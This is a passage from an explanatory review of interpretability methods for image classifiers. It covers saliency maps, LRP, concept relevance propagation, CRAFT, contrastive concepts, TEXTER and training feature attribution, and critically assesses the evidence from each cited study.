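Adding the concentration measure never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so a detector calibrated at the training hospital performed worse when used elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that monitoring should rely mainly on model confidence. Their measure reduces each map to a single number for a large anatomical region, so a radiologist might still notice a more specific fault, such as importance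 on a printed marker. But the result is strong evidence against treating a map that highlights the expected part of the chest as confirmation of the prediction.

### Studies with clinicians

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust*, radiologists named the heatmap and the confidence level for each finding as the most essential features of an X-ray system. Some also wanted to know why the system had reached its conclusion, and suggested it distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. A heatmap could highlight the same area for either.

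Radiologists who examined actual maps were less positive in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease. The seven participants complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, importance assigned to the wrong places and misaligned colour scales. Five said they fully distrusted the model and two tended to distrust it. Seven participants and one system are too few to show how common this reaction is, but the complaints match the faults measured in the chest X-ray benchmark.

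*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. However, the study did not include a second reading without maps, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the images. The maps were also unusually accurate, with the brightest point on the lesion in 91% of cases.

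Earlier studies suggest that the benefit depends on the user. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises 2023 work by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also describes their 2021 finding that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice but still rely on it. The radiologists in the muscle study might therefore rely on a misleading map despite their distrust.

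## From image regions to learned features

An importance map shows where the evidence for a label lies, but not what the classifier detected there. The toy horse map, for example, would look the same whether channel 1 detected the outline of a horse, brown fur or the grass under the hooves.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's black eye and red stripe, but it doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered. Maps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so location alone reveals little about how the classifier tells species apart.

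### What the inference assumes

Going from "this region is important" to "the network learned this feature" requires four premises:

1. The region affected the label's score. Hiding it can test this.
2. The property that the user names was responsible, and not another property of the same pixels. Testing this means changing one property at a time, for example by making a brown horse grey without altering its outline.
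3. The property matters in other images too. One map describes one prediction, so this requires many images.
4. The network's feature matches the user's name for it. A channel that a user calls "whiskers" may respond to any thin white line, so this requires a search for other images that activate the channel.

An ordinary importance map provides direct evidence only that the region affected the score, and only if the map is faithful.

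### A copyright tag on horse photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC 2007. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that compares small patches across the image with a set of typical patches, averages the results into one long vector and passes it to a linear classifier. The two models recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

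Their maps were very different. On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse, while almost all the relevance in the Fisher vector map lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the photograph, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. They also averaged the maps over a random sample of horse photographs, and the same corner stood out, so the classifier relied on it regularly. They state that the Fisher vector classifier would predict considerably worse without the tag, but they don't give the scores.

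Inferring the feature from the region is unusually safe here because little else in the corner could explain the relevance. Averaging worked only because the tag was usually in the same place. The maps still do not show whether the classifier responded to the letters, their colour or their contrast with the background.

To measure the use of context more generally, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the relevance outside and inside the object's bounding box:

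μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

In the toy horse map, the three positions outside the horse's box average 1/3 and the position inside has a value of 3, so μ is 0.11. A value above 1 would mean that pixels outside the box had more relevance on average than those inside. These are some of the results for PASCAL VOC:

| Label | μ, Fisher vectors | μ, network | Average precision, Fisher vectors | Average precision, network |
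|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 49.6% | 74.0% |

The ratio would not have exposed the copyright tag, because "horse" had only the eighth-highest value (0.40) of the 20 labels for the Fisher vector classifier. Looking at individual maps revealed the problem. The deep network used more context for "chair" than the Fisher vector classifier did, which counts against Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks ignore context.

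For "boat", the Fisher vector maps mostly highlighted the water below the hull. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the classifier would fail on boats out of the water. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The sheep maps are harder to interpret because most of the evidence for both classifiers lies inside the box. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from two example photographs that the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool and the network used the sheep's outline. Changing the wool while keeping the outline would have tested this, but they relied on how the maps looked.

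### Dividing a map between channels

Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), divides a label's map according to the channels that the evidence passed through. It modifies LRP as follows:

1. Start the backward pass from one label, as in ordinary LRP.
2. At a chosen layer, keep the relevance of one or more selected channels and set the relevance of all the others to 0.
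3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

In the toy network, the horse label's relevance of 4 splits into 3 through channel 1 and 1 through channel 2. The map for channel 1 is 3 on the horse and 0 elsewhere, and the map for channel 2 is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. The two maps add up to the original horse map.

This is more useful when several channels respond in the same place. In the earlier leakage example with an extra channel for legs, the ordinary horse map would show only a total of 2 on the person, while CRP would produce separate maps for the people and legs channels.

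A channel's map still does not show what the channel detects, so Achtibat and colleagues display it with reference images. They choose images in which the channel contributed most to a prediction, rather than the usual ones that activate it most strongly, and show only the relevant part of each. In one network, the images with the strongest activations suggested that a group of channels detected white strokes, but the images chosen by contribution showed that the network mainly used those channels to detect white strokes in written characters.

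For the woodpecker, CRP identified channels that the researchers named "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes". The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head.

The same channel can count for one label and against another. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that respond to buttons or keys. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. In a photograph of a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed. Because channels with similar responses can affect a label differently, a user needs to check their relevance as well as where they respond.

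Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people detect a fault. They trained one classifier that relied on a thick black border around the image and another that did not, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% for Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, despite doing worst. CRP had the lowest rating for clarity.

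The participants knew which fault to look for, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, so the study is weaker evidence that CRP would help someone find an unsuspected fault.

### Channels that respond to several things

CRP gives each channel its own map, but one channel may detect more than one thing. Achtibat and colleagues found an example in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, the map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark, and channel 361 was one of the channels responsible.

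Researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The classifier's confidence changed, but the watermark was not decisive because the network also used other evidence for the safe, which the map alone could not have shown.

They then searched for other classes that used channel 361. The channel detected similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. It also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are legitimate evidence for those classes.

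The name "watermark" therefore describes only part of what the channel does. Deleting the channel to remove the shortcut could make the network worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the shortcut separately for each affected class instead.

Sometimes several channels together represent one feature. A map for only one of them would show only part of what the network uses.

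### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for features that can involve many channels at once. Their method calls these features concepts and finds them separately for each class:

1. Collect images that the classifier assigns to the class, whether or not the prediction is correct.
2. Take random crops of these images and record the average response of every channel to each crop.
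3. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each list of responses as a sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative amounts. Each pattern is a concept.
4. Rank the concepts by how much the class score varies when their amounts change.
5. Show the crops that contain the most of each concept, and compute a map of where it occurs in the image to be explained.

If a concept is hard to recognise, CRAFT can divide it into more specific ones by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeating the factorisation on them in an earlier layer.

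Suppose some crops given to the toy network contain only a horse and others only a rider. Their channel responses point along (1, 0) or (0, 1), so factorising them into two concepts recovers the two channels. If every crop contains both in equal measure, all the responses point along (1, 1), and a single concept, "horse with rider", reproduces them perfectly, although the network has a separate channel for each object. The concepts therefore depend on which objects appear together in the crops as well as on the network.

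The ranking in step 4 uses total Sobol indices. A concept's index is the variance that remains in the score when all other concepts stay fixed, averaged over their values and divided by the total variance. Suppose the amounts of the two toy concepts, m₁ and m₂, vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The horse logit is −1 + 3m₁ + m₂, so the indices are 9/10 for the horse concept and 1/10 for the person concept.

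For the person label, the logit is −m₁ + 3m₂ and the indices are 1/10 and 9/10. The horse concept lowers the person score, but its index does not show the direction of the effect. A concept with an index near zero has little effect on a label's score, while one with a high index may raise or lower it.

Fel and colleagues demonstrate the method on a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary map did not explain the mistake. They named the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", and suggest that the network associated shovels with people clearing snow. This account is plausible, but both names are the researchers' interpretations of a few image crops.

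### How researchers check concepts and their names

Fel and colleagues tested whether people could recognize that the crops for a concept belong together. They showed participants five crops from one class, four with the same concept and one with a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For the more specific concepts from earlier layers, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

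This shows that people can see a common theme, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the network's internal responses and measured the change in the class score. The score changed faster when they removed concepts in the order given by the Sobol ranking than in the order given by an earlier gradient-based ranking.

Another approach rebuilds the prediction from the concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extracted six concepts for each ImageNet class, found an image crop matching each concept and combined the crops into one image. They used only crops from images the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the crops came from images classified as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

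A ResNet-50 classified the combined image as a basketball. The test succeeded for 710 of the 1,000 classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer, but for only 300 with concepts from an earlier layer. A success shows that the six crops together are enough for the prediction, but not that every concept is necessary or that a person would name them correctly.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether concepts help people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. For a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, participants who had learned from CRAFT were right 96% of the time in the last session, compared with 84% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps and 63% for those without explanations. For two similar species of fox, however, no method clearly helped, and participants with CRAFT scored 49%, compared with 59% for those without explanations.

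None of these experiments directly tests whether a channel's name is accurate. To check the name "red spot", for example, a researcher could recolour the woodpecker's head and record whether the channel's response falls, then add red spots to unrelated images and record whether it rises.

### Concepts for labels that appear together

In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) applied CRP and CRAFT to classifiers trained on 20 COCO labels. Many of these labels rarely appear alone. About 91% of the images with a backpack also contain a person, as do 93% of those with a kite.

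They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 and saved each network at many points during training. They then chose one good and one poor checkpoint of each. The good ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 83% and the poor one 58%.

Their main measure, concept distinctiveness, compares two concepts as directions in the network's responses:

distinctiveness = 1 − cosine similarity

If one toy concept is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1), they have no channels in common and their distinctiveness is 1. If the second concept is (1, 1), it falls to 0.29. These are the CRAFT results for "person":

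| Network | Distinctiveness | Concept error | Confusion with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, good version | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, poor version | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, good version | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor version | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Amjad and colleagues conclude that more distinct concepts reduce confusion between labels. The four rows fit this, but the good versions were also better classifiers overall. Training could have improved the concepts and the predictions separately, and two versions of each network are too few to tell whether it did.

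Concept error depends on a subjective judgement. Amjad and colleagues counted a concept as correct if it belonged to the labelled object and as an error if it came from the surroundings. They call this a rough ground truth and recommend a structured study with human participants. The values also differ within the paper. The good ResNet-50 has a concept error of 0.20 for "person" in one table and 0.73 in another.

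People featured heavily in the good VGG-16's concepts for "tennis racket". This could mean that the network uses players to recognise rackets, or that the crops just contained both, as in the "horse with rider" example. Hiding the player and measuring the racket score would help separate these explanations, but the researchers do not report doing so. The example is also puzzling because "tennis racket" is not in their table of the 20 labels.

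A ResNet-50 classifying photographs taken from trains showed a similar pattern. It reached an accuracy of 96%, but its CRP maps for "person" assigned high relevance to platforms and staircases, where people usually stood. The dataset had no labels for either, so counting which labels appear together would have missed the connection. If the network needs this background, it could fail to detect a person on the open track. Testing it on photographs of people there would show whether it does.

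### Concepts that separate two labels

Explanations for similar labels can look almost the same. Herdt and Otero Baguer found that the crops for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" were nearly indistinguishable, and the combined malamute image scored only 0.14 for malamute. When they chose concepts that separated the two breeds, the score rose to 0.50.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) compare labels using concepts like those in CRAFT. They take the difference between two logits as the target score, then use Integrated Gradients to divide it among the concepts. A positive value favours the first label and a negative value favours the second.

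They also show how each concept affects the two logits separately. In the toy network, the person adds 1 to the horse logit and 3 to the person logit, so it supports both labels. Comparing "horse" with "person" gives only the difference, −2, which could suggest that the person counts against "horse". Contrastive maps usually don't show whether a concept counts against a label or supports both labels unequally, which matters when both are present.

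Visser and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, one concept that ranked highly for "beagle" overall mattered much less to the difference between the two logits. Another clearly favoured "foxhound", although it came from the set of concepts for beagles. Several concepts raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled. The cancellation was less pronounced for beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, a pair the network confused less often.

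Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the two classes' logits more than removing two random concepts. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class. Visser and colleagues used a different set of concepts for each class and did not test multi-label images, where one set of concepts shared by all labels would make comparisons easier.

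### Explanations in words

A text explanation tries to name the feature directly. TEXTER, the method introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, produces short phrases for each label that a classifier reports:

1. Use Integrated Gradients to find the six internal units that contribute most to the label's logit.
2. Generate an artificial image that activates these units strongly.
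3. Convert the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's feature space.
4. Compare the result with a bank of phrases and return the three that match best.

On PASCAL VOC, TEXTER explained a "person" prediction with "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". For "TV monitor", it gave "high definition display", "flat screen" and "tv stand". A TV stand often appears with a monitor, so the method can reveal context as well as parts of the labelled object.

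Single units were a poor starting point in transformers. The researchers generated artificial images from the main units of a vision transformer and fed them back to it. The transformer gave these images the original label only 11% of the time, compared with 99% when the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the features as a longer list with only a few active entries. This fits the evidence that one unit can respond to several things.

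TEXTER can use only the phrases in its bank. For each class, a language model generates 100 phrases from the class name and a vision-language model generates 30 from the photograph. The language model is unlikely to produce "copyright tag" for a horse. The vision-language model might, but only if it detects the tag. TEXTER could therefore give a sensible phrase about manes to explain a classifier that relies on the tag.

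TEXTER's main evaluation also favours TEXTER, because it measures how well the phrases match the method's own artificial images. When the researchers compared phrases with the original ImageNet photographs instead, the older Text-To-Concept method did better. They argue that this comparison measures how well the phrases describe the photograph, not how well they explain the prediction.

A more independent test used another model to find the region that each phrase described, then added or removed that region. For a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, TEXTER had an insertion score of 0.490, compared with 0.482 for random phrases (higher is better), and a deletion score of 0.280, compared with 0.300 (lower is better). The advantage was larger for some other networks. The test covered only the highest-scoring label in each of 100 photographs, so it does not show whether the phrases for a second label in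 the same photograph are correct.

### Tracing a feature to the training images

A classifier can also make a mistake because something is missing from an image, and then no region of that image shows the cause. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrate this with a classifier that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom-right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified images of sheep without it as cows.

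For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. Bacha and George instead looked for the cause in the training images. Their method, training feature attribution, works in three steps:

1. For a test image and a training image, calculate how the network's weights would need to change to reduce the loss on each.
2. Measure the cosine similarity of the two changes. If it is high, training on one image should also reduce the loss on the other.
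3. Compute the gradient of this similarity with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the training image.

The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square. The method therefore located the shortcut even though the test image did not contain it.

The map of a training image also changes with the prediction being explained. Bacha and George mapped a PASCAL VOC training photograph of a person and a dog. The map highlighted the person for a test image labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog". If a test image has several labels, explaining one of them requires the gradient of that label's BCE penalty alone.

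The maps were tested on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using images held back from training. Only the most important 20% of the pixels in an image were kept, the network was trained on that reduced image for one more step, and the loss was measured on a related test image. The loss fell by an average of 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when a random 20% of the pixels were kept instead. The difference was no longer statistically significant when 70% of the pixels were kept.

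This supports the ranking of pixels, but only for a single extra training step, which may not reflect how the network originally learned the feature. The result is still a map of regions, so it can locate the red square in the training images but can't show whether the network learned the square's colour, shape or position in the corner.
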